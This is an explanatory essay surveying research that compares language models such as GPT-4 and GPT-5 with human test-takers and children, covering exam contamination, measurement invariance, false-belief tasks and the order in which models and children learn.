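OpenAI found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam questions during training. For each exam, it removed those questions, recalculated the score and reported the lower of the two results. This is a sensible precaution, but it can miss a reworded question or a discussion of the same problem. OpenAI also dropped BIG-bench, a large benchmark, from its results after discovering that parts of it had accidentally got into the training data. Outsiders couldn't repeat the checks. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*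 (2023) objects that OpenAI's test data were not available, and cites evidence gathered by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that GPT-4 had trained on some of the tests it took.

A new exam avoids most of the problem. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the 2023 JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, which came out in June 2023, after GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 49 of the 229 marks available for questions without images. Scaled to the full 360 marks, its score would be 77, between the scores needed for the top 20% (about 70) and the top 10% (about 97). This is a high rank in a strong group, since the applicants had already passed a qualifying exam. But this scaling is valid only if GPT-4 would have done equally well on the questions with images, which it never attempted. With no marks on those, it would have scored 49 and missed the top 20%.

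*ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* reports that GPT-4 got 24 of 40 points on a university algorithms exam. That was the same as the average student and 3.5 points more than GPT-3.5, although the markers knew which answers came from the model. This score is less impressive than GPT-4's 99th percentile in biology, and it fits the description of a smart high schooler or a little better.

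So the label was literally right. GPT-4 outscored most high school test takers on the SAT and many AP exams, and these students are more academic than high schoolers in general. Contamination can't plausibly explain all of these results. The gains over GPT-3.5 were also large, from the 40th to the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and from a 1, the lowest grade, to a 4 in AP calculus. But GPT-4 didn't improve on every exam, and neither model scored above a 2 in AP English or a 4 out of 6 in GRE writing.

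Two comparisons with GPT-4's base model bear on Aschenbrenner's idea of hobbling. On multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI's base model did as well on average as the version trained on human feedback, but on METR's practical tasks, the released version did far better than the base model. The exams measured abilities that GPT-4 already had after pre-training, while the improvements it most needed before it could do a job were in other areas.

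### Whether an exam measures the same thing in a model

Even if there were no contamination and every percentile were correct, GPT-4 scoring like a smart high schooler would not by itself show that it has a smart high schooler's abilities. Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and they establish this for a particular population. A test that is valid for teenagers may not be valid for a language model.

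Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, offer the comparison of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero doesn't mean the robot has died. The formal condition that exams would have to meet is measurement invariance. Let ξ be the ability that a test is meant to measure, and X the score on one of its questions. A standard model of the relation is

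X = α + λξ + ε

where α is the score that someone gets with none of the ability, λ (the factor loading) is the gain in score for each unit of ability, and ε is random error. A test is invariant between two groups if people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. If α or λ differs between the groups, the same score stands for different amounts of ability.

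Suppose students taking a history exam score 10 points plus 8 for every unit of historical understanding, so a student with 9 units gets 82. Language models score 70 points plus 2 per unit, because they can recall so many facts that they need little understanding to answer most of the questions. A model with only 6 units also gets 82. Anyone who interprets the model's score on the students' scale will credit it with 9 units, 50% more than it has. They will also underestimate its progress, since eight extra points indicate one more unit in a student but four in a model.

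Researchers test for invariance by giving the same questions to large samples of people and models and estimating α and λ separately for each group. One model's score on one exam can't show whether invariance holds. There are now thousands of models to sample from, though many are variants of one another. Most of the direct evidence so far concerns attitudes and personality, not knowledge. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. According to Sühr and colleagues' summary, the questionnaires' rankings of models did not match how the models behaved in related tasks. That is a reason to check exams in the same way, but it doesn't show that exams would fail.

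Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few exam questions are enough to test a student because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions will reveal the error. Examiners look for a small set of questions that nobody with one of the usual misconceptions can answer correctly. This works for a model only if its possible misconceptions are the same as people's. A model with some other misconception could answer the whole set correctly and still not have grasped the concept.

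Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models released after GPT-4 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by recognising examples, producing new ones, or editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. They failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% at editing. They made mistakes in about 27% of recognition cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one exchange, GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then agreed that the word did not rhyme.

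The comparison with people is weaker than the rest of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues largely assume that someone who can define a concept can also use it, but most teachers have met a pupil who memorized the definition of a sonnet and couldn't write one. A human control group might have failed a fair number of these tasks. But few people would explain a rhyme scheme, break it within four lines and immediately notice that they had done so, and an exam score normally rules out that combination.

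### Consultants with GPT-4

Exams are at best a stand-in for work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the study by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues that gave jaggedness its name, tested GPT-4 on work tasks. The peer-reviewed journal *Organization Science* published it in March 2026 (Harvard, 2026).

The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. About half did 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities. They had to think of new products for an imaginary shoe company, choose one, plan its launch and write persuasively about it. The other half got one problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4. They had to decide which of a company's three brands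 deserved investment, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but a consultant who read the interviews carefully would see that it was misleading.

The 2023 working paper found that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the shoe company's tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and produced answers that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. Consultants with below-average baseline scores improved on them by 43%, and those with above-average scores by 17%. On the brand problem, consultants with GPT-4 did worse. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the training. The training in how to use the model evidently did not help consultants notice that it was wrong, and may have made them trust it more.

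The label "smart high schooler" would lead readers to underestimate both how much GPT-4 helped the consultants and how much it hurt their work. No one would expect a high schooler to improve professional consultants' work by 40%. Nor would anyone expect the consultants to do worse after asking a teenager for advice, since they would check the teenager's reasoning before recommending an investment. The experiment doesn't show how often consultants encounter tasks on which GPT-4 misleads them, because it included only one, which the researchers designed for that purpose. It does show that, within the same job, GPT-4 can greatly improve work on some tasks and greatly worsen it on others that look similar.

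*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that confirms the gains. Nearly 800 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for real product needs, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. But the experiment included no task like the brand problem, so it did not test whether newer models still mislead professionals as GPT-4 did.

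### What people infer from a right answer

Before delegating a task to a model, people have to guess whether it can do the task. A stage label makes the guess easier because most people have some idea of what a high schooler can do. People also seem to place chatbots on a rough scale of this kind on their own. Stone (2025) surveyed 529 people for *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants and animals but below that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of all the others except robots, so its position on the scale depended on which capacity they were rating.

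Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Respondents in an online survey first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and could revise their estimate. The survey, which never named a model, gathered 18,972 of these before-and-after judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

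Most respondents did not change their estimate when the pairs of questions were chosen at random. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model called BERT to pick out pairs likely to change people's minds, and concentrated on those. Given one pair that had changed respondents' minds and one that hadn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, which means that people generalise in regular ways. A wrong answer influences them more than a right one, especially when the question is easy. For example, people who see a model get a basic question about colour wrong also doubt its ability in chemistry, whereas a right answer barely changes their estimate.

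These rules work well for judging people, but they failed with Meta's Llama 2. The model calculated a quantity in economics correctly but got a plain arithmetic problem wrong. It also correctly answered a question about players swapping positions in a soccer team, then missed an almost identical one. In each case, respondents who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

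A model can therefore be better at everything and still do worse in use. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a gap that no student would have. A user correctly concludes that the weaker model is only good for arithmetic and gives it nothing else, so it gets every question right. The same user sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, assumes that it can do all of mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, of which it gets a third wrong.

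To see whether real models behave like this, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. For a question with outcome y (1 if the model is right, 0 if wrong) and a person's confidence b that the model will be right, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The first term rewards confidence in a right answer, and the second rewards doubt about a wrong one. The weight α reflects how serious mistakes are, and corresponds to a person who uses the model only when confidence reaches α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. In the second case, foreseeing an error counts 99 times as much as foreseeing a success. The scores are then rescaled to between 0 and 1.

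At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and the weakest model, a small one called Alpaca, came last with 0.466. At 99%, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The larger models answered more questions correctly, but they also gave people unjustified confidence about the rest.

The reversal calls for caution because the difference at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, and GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. The confidence values were also BERT's predictions of what people would think, not the judgments of people with something at stake. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with current models, and three more years of using chatbots may have changed what people expect of them. But experience may not correct every misjudgment. In the economic model in *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), people who judge AI by human standards can indefinitely overuse it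 for some tasks and underuse it for others. Underuse could persist because someone who never gives a model a task never finds out that it would have succeeded.

### A model of errors that users can't see

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) works out how hidden unevenness in an AI system's abilities should affect a user's decisions. He describes a bridge whose pylons are the tasks that the system can do correctly. Between pylons, the system has to fill in the answer from the nearest points it has, so its answers are less reliable on longer spans. If the spans alternate between two metres and eight, the average span is five metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate six metres and knows only the five-metre average will cross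 a bridge that is too dangerous for them.

The full version replaces the bridge with a line of possible tasks, on which the correct answer changes irregularly from each task to the next. Pylons fall on the line at random, λ of them per unit of length. For a task between two pylons at a and b, the expected squared error of the best possible guess is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

which is zero at either pylon and largest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap, it equals one sixth of the gap's length. The average gap is 1/λ long, but a task chosen at random is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one, and the gap around it averages 2/λ. The error that a user experiences is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what someone would calculate from the average gap. Gans sets the benefit of using the system at 1 − σ²/q, where a low q means that errors are costly or hard to check. Users who can't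 see the gaps should rely on the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

Users who can see the gaps do much better. They use the system for tasks in short gaps, avoid it in long ones, and gain something even from a system that they would be right to refuse if they couldn't see the gaps. The consultants with the brand problem couldn't see them. Many would presumably have put GPT-4 aside if they had known that this problem lay in a gap. Those with extra training did no better, which fits Gans's conclusion that learning where a system works is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once.

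A critic could object that the doubling assumes users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, while real users mostly bring common tasks, on which training data are plentiful. Such users would meet fewer long gaps than Gans calculates. The doubling also depends on a benchmark that counts every gap once, whatever its length, and few benchmarks work that way. The argument is more robust in its claim that users can't tell from an average score which side of the line their own task is on.

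Gans also uses the model to explain why surprising failures persist as AI improves. In the model, scale reduces errors without spreading them more evenly. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to one metre and four metres, which makes every crossing safer, but 80% of the user's route is still on the longer spans.

This result assumes that new pylons are spread evenly, but developers since GPT-4 have trained models intensively on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Later models did far better on some of the exams where GPT-4 had done worst. In December 2024, less than two years after reporting GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392, OpenAI announced a rating of 2,727 for a reasoning model called o3, which put it ahead of nearly all the site's human contestants. Abilities in other areas did not necessarily improve. Mancoridis and colleagues tested two models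 from the Chinese company DeepSeek: V3, and R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3's base model to reason. After defining a concept correctly, V3 failed 36% of the editing tasks and R1 failed 52%.

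## Language models given tests made for children

The description of GPT-2 as a preschooler was based on an impression, but psychologists have tests with norms for preschool children. Several groups of researchers have given such tests to AI systems and looked up the age that matched each score.

### A preschool IQ test

The Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence is an IQ test that a psychologist gives to one young child at a time. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave the verbal part to ConceptNet, which is a database of common-sense facts collected from web users, not a language model. ConceptNet stores each fact as two concepts and a relation between them, and Ohlsson and colleagues wrote a few hundred lines of code to turn the test questions into searches.

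The test compares each child with others of the same age. The average score on every subtest is 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The table shows ConceptNet's scores based on the norms for children who have just turned four. The publisher keeps the real questions secret, so Ohlsson and colleagues made up the examples.

| Subtest | Example | ConceptNet's score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
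| Similarities | What are a pen and a pencil? | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word reasoning | Name something square that you can see through and open | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

Three of the subtests together give a verbal IQ. IQ depends on the child's age, and ConceptNet, a database, has no age, so Ohlsson and colleagues scored it at several ages. Its verbal IQ was 100 when scored as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old. An IQ of 100 is average, so ConceptNet had a mental age of four in Binet and Simon's sense. But the rules let the examiner choose among the subtests, and ConceptNet's three best put it at the 79th percentile of four-year-olds, while its three worst put it at the 21st.

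ConceptNet's mistakes were also unlike a child's. One question gave three clues to an animal: the male has a mane, it lives in Africa, and it is a big yellowish-brown cat. The system's first answer was "dog" and its second was "farm". Ohlsson and colleagues denied that the system had a four-year-old's verbal abilities, and offered the test only as a way to measure and compare AI systems.

The test questions were secret, and ConceptNet's creators had probably never thought about them, so the norms can fairly show how its score ranks among those of four-year-olds. The norms still don't support any conclusion about what else ConceptNet can do, so keeping the questions secret isn't enough to make children's norms suitable for a machine.

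OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced even stranger scores when told to act as a child of a given age. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ten browser tasks modelled on the Wechsler test for schoolchildren and converted the model's results with age norms. The table restates them as IQ points, with 100 as the average for the age.

| Ability | GPT-5.4 as a 7-year-old | GPT-5.4 as a 16-year-old |
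|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 180 | 137 |
| Working memory | 180 | 167 |
| Visual and abstract reasoning | 70 | 52 |
| Processing speed | 79 | 68 |
| Full scale | 131 | 103 |

The method that gave ConceptNet an age of four gives GPT-5.4 an age of about 16, although none of GPT-5.4's four abilities is close to average for that age. If scores followed a normal distribution, about one child in 20 million would have an IQ of 180, and no publisher has tested enough children to set a norm at that level. The numbers are also rough because the tasks were new and the norms came from a different set of questions. Telling GPT-5.4 to act younger made hardly any difference, as it earned 53% of the available points as a seven-year-old and 52% as a 16-year-old.

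### An age from Piaget's stages

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided the development of thinking into four stages, starting in infancy and ending with the abstract reasoning that begins around age 12. *CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,220 multiple-choice questions about ten abilities from his theory. One of the easiest is whether a ball is still on the table after a cloth covers it. Some of the hardest involve putting a list of activities in an order that follows several rules.

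To convert scores into ages, Wang and colleagues gave a shorter questionnaire to people aged 6 to 20. They received 207 and kept 141, mostly discarding the rest because people had rushed them. They then corrected for guessing. On a question with k options, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1/(k − 1), so random guessing averages zero. Finally, they fitted the formula

age = b + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄

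where A₁ to A₄ are a person's average scores on the four stages. They chose the constant b and the weights w to predict the ages of 80% of the participants as closely as possible. The predictions for the other 20% had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their real ages. The formula put GPT-3.5 at 16.1, GPT-4 at 20.0 and a comparison group of adults at 21.5.

The high correlation shows that the formula works for people of these ages. Applying it to a model assumes that the model's scores on the four stages are correlated as a person's are, because in a weighted sum a high score on one stage can offset a low score on another. GPT-3.5 scored 7% on planning after the correction for guessing, barely better than chance, but the formula still gave it an age of 16. GPT-4 scored 99% on deduction and 59% on planning, while the adults scored 100% and 96%.

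The formula also limits which ages are possible. It gives an age of about 3.7 for guessing every answer and about 23 for a perfect score, using constants worked out from the published weights and scores. OPT-125M, a tiny model that did little better than guessing, came out at 4.8, below the age of anyone who filled in the questionnaire. The conversion of GPT-4's score does fall within the range of the data, but the formula could not give any future model an age much above that of the adults.

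The norms are least informative about the early stages. Piaget studied babies by hiding objects and watching whether they searched, and no baby could answer a written question about a ball under a cloth. A language model can answer one by drawing on a textbook on child development. So the norms show that GPT-4 did about as well as a 20-year-old on this questionnaire, but not that it passed through Piaget's stages. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026), which uses a different theory of stages, is more careful. It reports that larger and newer models tend to write answers that get higher ratings, but treats each rating as describing the text, not the writer's stage of development.

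### The false-belief task

Much of the research compares models with children on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. The usual test is the false-belief task, in which the child has to predict what someone who is wrong about the facts will think or do. Children can generally pass simple versions from about age four.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023; final version in *PNAS*, 2024), Kosinski gave 40 such tasks to 11 language models. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and doesn't look inside, but she reads the label. The model has to complete two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, and the right answer is popcorn. In the other, she phones a friend to say what she has found, and the right answer is chocolate, because she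 believes the label.

A model could get this right by assuming that people in such stories are always mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three versions in which Sam is not mistaken: she looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag really contains. He also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four versions. That makes eight stories, each with two sentences to complete, and a model had to complete all 16 correctly to solve the task. In the other kind of task, someone moves an object while its owner is away.

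These controls changed the results greatly. The first column shows scores from before Kosinski revised the stories and added the controls, and the ages are those of children who scored similarly.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, January 2022 version | 70% (age six) | 5% (below age three) |
| GPT-3, November 2022 version | 90% (age seven) | 20% (below age three) |
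| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 95% | 75% (age six) |

The two earlier ages come from the March version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). The age given to the November 2022 model later fell by more than four years, though the model had not changed. A psychologist who made a children's test stricter would collect new norms, but Kosinski compared both sets of results with ordinary children's scores from a survey of 178 studies.

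This makes GPT-4's age of six hard to interpret. Kosinski notes that his scoring was stricter than is usual in studies of people. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to complete about 98% of the sentences correctly to solve 75% of the tasks. Six-year-olds who had to get all 16 sentences right might well solve fewer than 75%, so the match may make GPT-4 look younger than a fair comparison would. The result shows only that GPT-4 could tell when a character would be mistaken, in most stories and under fairly strict conditions.

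Kosinski also took precautions against memorised answers. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before September of that year. Kosinski accepts that the training data almost certainly included descriptions of the classic experiments. He argues that memorising an old story would not be enough, because a model would have to change its answer for the controls and the swapped versions. He adds that children also seem to learn about other minds partly from stories and conversation.

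### Small changes to the story

Before Kosinski added the controls, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman found that the November 2022 model was easy to fool. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he made eight changes to Kosinski's stories that should have changed or removed the false belief. The percentages are the probabilities the model gave to the wrong answer.

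| Change to the story | Wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her what is in the bag | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| A cat moves between two see-through containers | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| The person who moves the cat phones the owner about it | 97% |
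| The question is about the person who moved the cat | 99% |

When Ullman asked what Sam would be delighted to eat from the transparent bag, the model favoured popcorn, but an accidental double space in the story made it favour chocolate instead.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. In his example, a machine that answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 shouldn't be considered 99% able to multiply, because a general method of multiplication would work for both. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show how often a model succeeds. He also suggested that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency, just as poor children once failed an intelligence test question because they had never heard of a regatta.

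Kosinski and Ullman were partly answering different questions. Users can judge from Kosinski's success rate how often to expect a correct answer. Ullman wanted to know whether the model had a general method, and its failures are better evidence on that question. Kosinski's own controls support Ullman's position on the older model. Revising the stories reduced its score from 90% to 60%, and adding stories without a false belief reduced it to 20%.

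Later evidence on transparency favours Kosinski. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That is a serious gap in common sense, but not obviously a failure to understand beliefs.

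Ullman had also assumed that his changes would make no difference to people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave the altered stories to 757 people and to GPT models. The models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Like the models, they may have followed the familiar story without noticing what had changed. An error on one of these stories is therefore weaker evidence against a model than it first seemed.

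### Wider comparisons with children and adults

Kosinski took his child scores from other people's studies. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues instead tested 73 children aged 7 to 10 at two schools in the Netherlands, and gave the same questions to 11 models. The younger children answered false-belief questions and the Strange Stories, which are about white lies, sarcasm and other remarks that aren't literally true. The older ones answered questions about what one character thinks another character thinks, up to five levels deep.

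Most of the models did worse than the children, but GPT-4 did better overall. Part of its lead on the false-belief stories came from the way the children took the test. The seven- and eight-year-olds earned only 45% of the points on the simple story, which most children can pass years earlier. They had to read it on a screen, type an answer and explain it, and the explanation was worth twice as many points as the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues say that this made the test harder for the children.

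The study also measured how much familiarity with the test helped. It used three versions of each false-belief story and Strange Story, which were the original, a copy with new names and objects, and a completely new story with the same point. Rewriting the Strange Stories made almost no difference to the larger models' scores. But on completely new stories that asked what one character believed about another's belief, even GPT-4 scored well below the children. Comparing GPT-4 with children is therefore a better guide to how well it understands sarcasm than to how well it understands beliefs about beliefs.

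Strachan and colleagues compared three models with adults on five kinds of test, using both published and newly written questions. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, hints and the Strange Stories. It did about as well on the new questions as on the published ones. It did worse than people only on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, not knowing that they are new. GPT-4 identified the insult but did not conclude that Lisa didn't know, because this wasn't stated in the story. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every answer right.

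Llama 2, the weakest of the three models on the other tests, scored higher than people on the faux pas test. Further tests suggested that it did so only because it tended to assume that speakers don't know things, which is the right answer in every faux pas story. So GPT-4 had the ability being tested but scored lower than Llama 2, which probably lacked it. Comparing their scores with age norms would not have revealed this.

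### Newer models

Models from 2025 no longer make most of these errors. In one experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-4o sometimes chose the container that now stood where the correct one had been. GPT-5 gave the correct container a probability of about 100% every time, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

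*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gave GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini the tests from the 2023 study of schoolchildren. All four did almost perfectly, including on the questions about beliefs about beliefs that GPT-4 had failed. The paper also added new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case his paper was in the models' training data. The models now rarely made mistakes on the stories with the transparent bag, the trusted friend and the self-written label.

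Two of Ullman's changes still caused the models to make mistakes. In one new story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves the flower onto a suitcase. Adu would see the flower when he came back into the room, but all four models predicted that he would look on the chest. Claude's summary of its reasoning described the story as "a classic false belief task". The models also did badly when an object was moved between see-through containers, although GPT-5 got half marks.

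De Haan and colleagues think that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the room, and that the models have become better at finding correct answers without acquiring a new kind of reasoning. But Claude's remark also fits a simpler explanation, that the model recognised a famous test and gave the famous answer. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, had predicted this kind of mistake, writing that a model trained specifically on such tasks would attribute false beliefs where there are none, for example when a container is transparent. It is difficult to choose between the explanations because people also fail some of Ullman's stories.

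### What a pass means for a machine

Kosinski originally argued that the results meant either that the models have a theory of mind or that the tests psychologists have used for decades don't measure it. Ullman rejected this choice. He argued that a test can be valid for children but not for machines, because we know something about how children work and how little text they have come across. Measurement invariance is thus a problem for false-belief tests as well as for history exams.

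Van Duijn and colleagues explain that a false-belief story is a useful quick test for children because decades of research have shown that those who do well on it also tend to have various other social and cognitive abilities in real life. At the time of their paper, nobody had established this link for language models. Pang and colleagues likewise want evidence from several kinds of test, including some that look nothing like the published ones, before anyone credits a model with a theory of mind.

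There is still a strong case that the models have a real but narrow competence. GPT-4 coped with new stories, swapped details and most of the controls, and newer models cope with nearly all of Ullman's changes. Memorised answers can't plausibly explain all of that. Kosinski adds that a machine that behaves as if it understands people's beliefs matters in practice, whether or not it really understands them. Current models are at least as good as the children in these studies at predicting what a mistaken character in a short story will do.

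An age implies much more than that, because a six-year-old also uses an understanding of beliefs to keep secrets, play tricks and comfort friends. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) comes closer to testing this by having models and people plan actions that will give someone else a particular belief. The published differences between scores imply that people succeeded on about 55% of the tasks in which that belief had to be false. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%. Two older, smaller Claude models almost never succeeded.

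## The order in which models and children learn

Stage labels describe a series of models as if they were one child growing up, which suggests that models acquire abilities in about the same order as children. Researchers can check this within the training of a single model by saving copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and testing each one. This lets them test a model more often, and on more things, than they could test a toddler.

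### Grammar

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models from scratch on Wikipedia articles, changing only the random settings. Every 100 training steps, they gave the models 96 language tests. Each test consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. All 48 models ended up above chance on 64 of the tests, and they learned these in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.74.

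The comparison with children used home recordings, made by other researchers, of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 months to almost six years. Children first produce simple sentences ("The boy sang"), then questions ("What sound does a cow make?") and later relative clauses ("The boy that I saw sang"). Of the 48 models, 46 learned to match verbs to their subjects in these three kinds of sentence in that order. A random order would match the children's one time in six, so the agreement isn't luck, although the models' results are far from independent because they share the same design and training text.

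The match between the order in which models and children learn is less solid than it looks, because it depends on what counts as having learned a skill. When Evanson and colleagues compared models with children, they counted a skill as learned once a model's accuracy passed 55%. They also measured how long each model took to reach 90% of its final accuracy, and by that measure subject-verb agreement in simple sentences was one of the last skills the models learned. For relative clauses, the models also relied on the shortcut of matching the verb to the nearest noun. When that noun and the subject differed in number, they did no better than chance. A larger GPT-2 trained on over 200 times as much text got more than 75% of such cases right.

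Scores on about 95% of the tests, including hard ones, began to improve within the first 300 training steps, and the skills differed mainly in how fast they grew. The results showed no sign of stages in which one skill begins to develop only after another. Children may also learn skills in parallel, but recordings of their speech are too sparse to tell.

For a wider range of skills, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that models of different families and sizes learn in much the same order. They first learn to copy text, then to manipulate words in simple ways, pick facts out of a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple knowledge of the world come next, and arithmetic in several steps and more complex reasoning come last. Models learn tasks that combine skills after learning the individual skills. So they go from simple to complex, but what is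 simple for them differs from what is simple for a child, since a three-year-old knows a lot about the world but can't copy out a sentence.

The order also varies with the training text. According to *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), models trained on speech to children learn the meanings of verbs well before they learn grammar, while models trained on written text learn the two at about the same time. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined checkpoints of general-purpose models and found that the models learn how words are formed long before their representations of meaning stabilize.

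### Words

Models and children differ most clearly in vocabulary. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) studied 611 words from a checklist that parents use to report what their children say. They trained four models on novels and Wikipedia and measured each model's surprisal at a word, which is −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave the word where it occurred. A word counted as learned by a model when its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached, and by children at the age when half of them say it. The table gives some of the words learned earliest and latest.

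| | Models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Learned first | a, and, for, he, it, the, you | baby, ball, daddy, dog, moo, shoe, yum |
| Learned last | crayon, giraffe, pancake, slipper, yum, zebra | above, country, each, if, which, would |

How often a word occurred in the training text explained at least 91% of the variation in when the models learned it, while how often adults said a word explained only about 1% of the variation in when children learned it. Children learn words for things they can see or touch earlier than abstract words, but this distinction made no difference to when the models learned a word. The models also learned longer words sooner, the opposite of children. Both children and three of the four models tended to learn words from longer sentences later.

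Chang and Bergen also found that the models first predicted words by overall frequency, as if they had no context, then by the neighbouring words, and only later by anything subtler. This explains the list, since a model reduces its errors most by learning to expect "the", while a child may get a ball by saying "ball" but gets nothing by saying "the".

Changing the training text doesn't seem to bring models' order of learning much closer to children's, so the rarity of words like "giraffe" and "pancake" in Wikipedia probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained small models on transcripts from cameras that children wore at home and on artificial conversations with a two-year-old. They first predicted when children learn a word from its frequency, concreteness and part of speech. Adding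 the order in which the models had learned the words did not improve the prediction. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish, found that a model whose predictions match adults' reading well adds almost nothing to explaining when children learn nouns.

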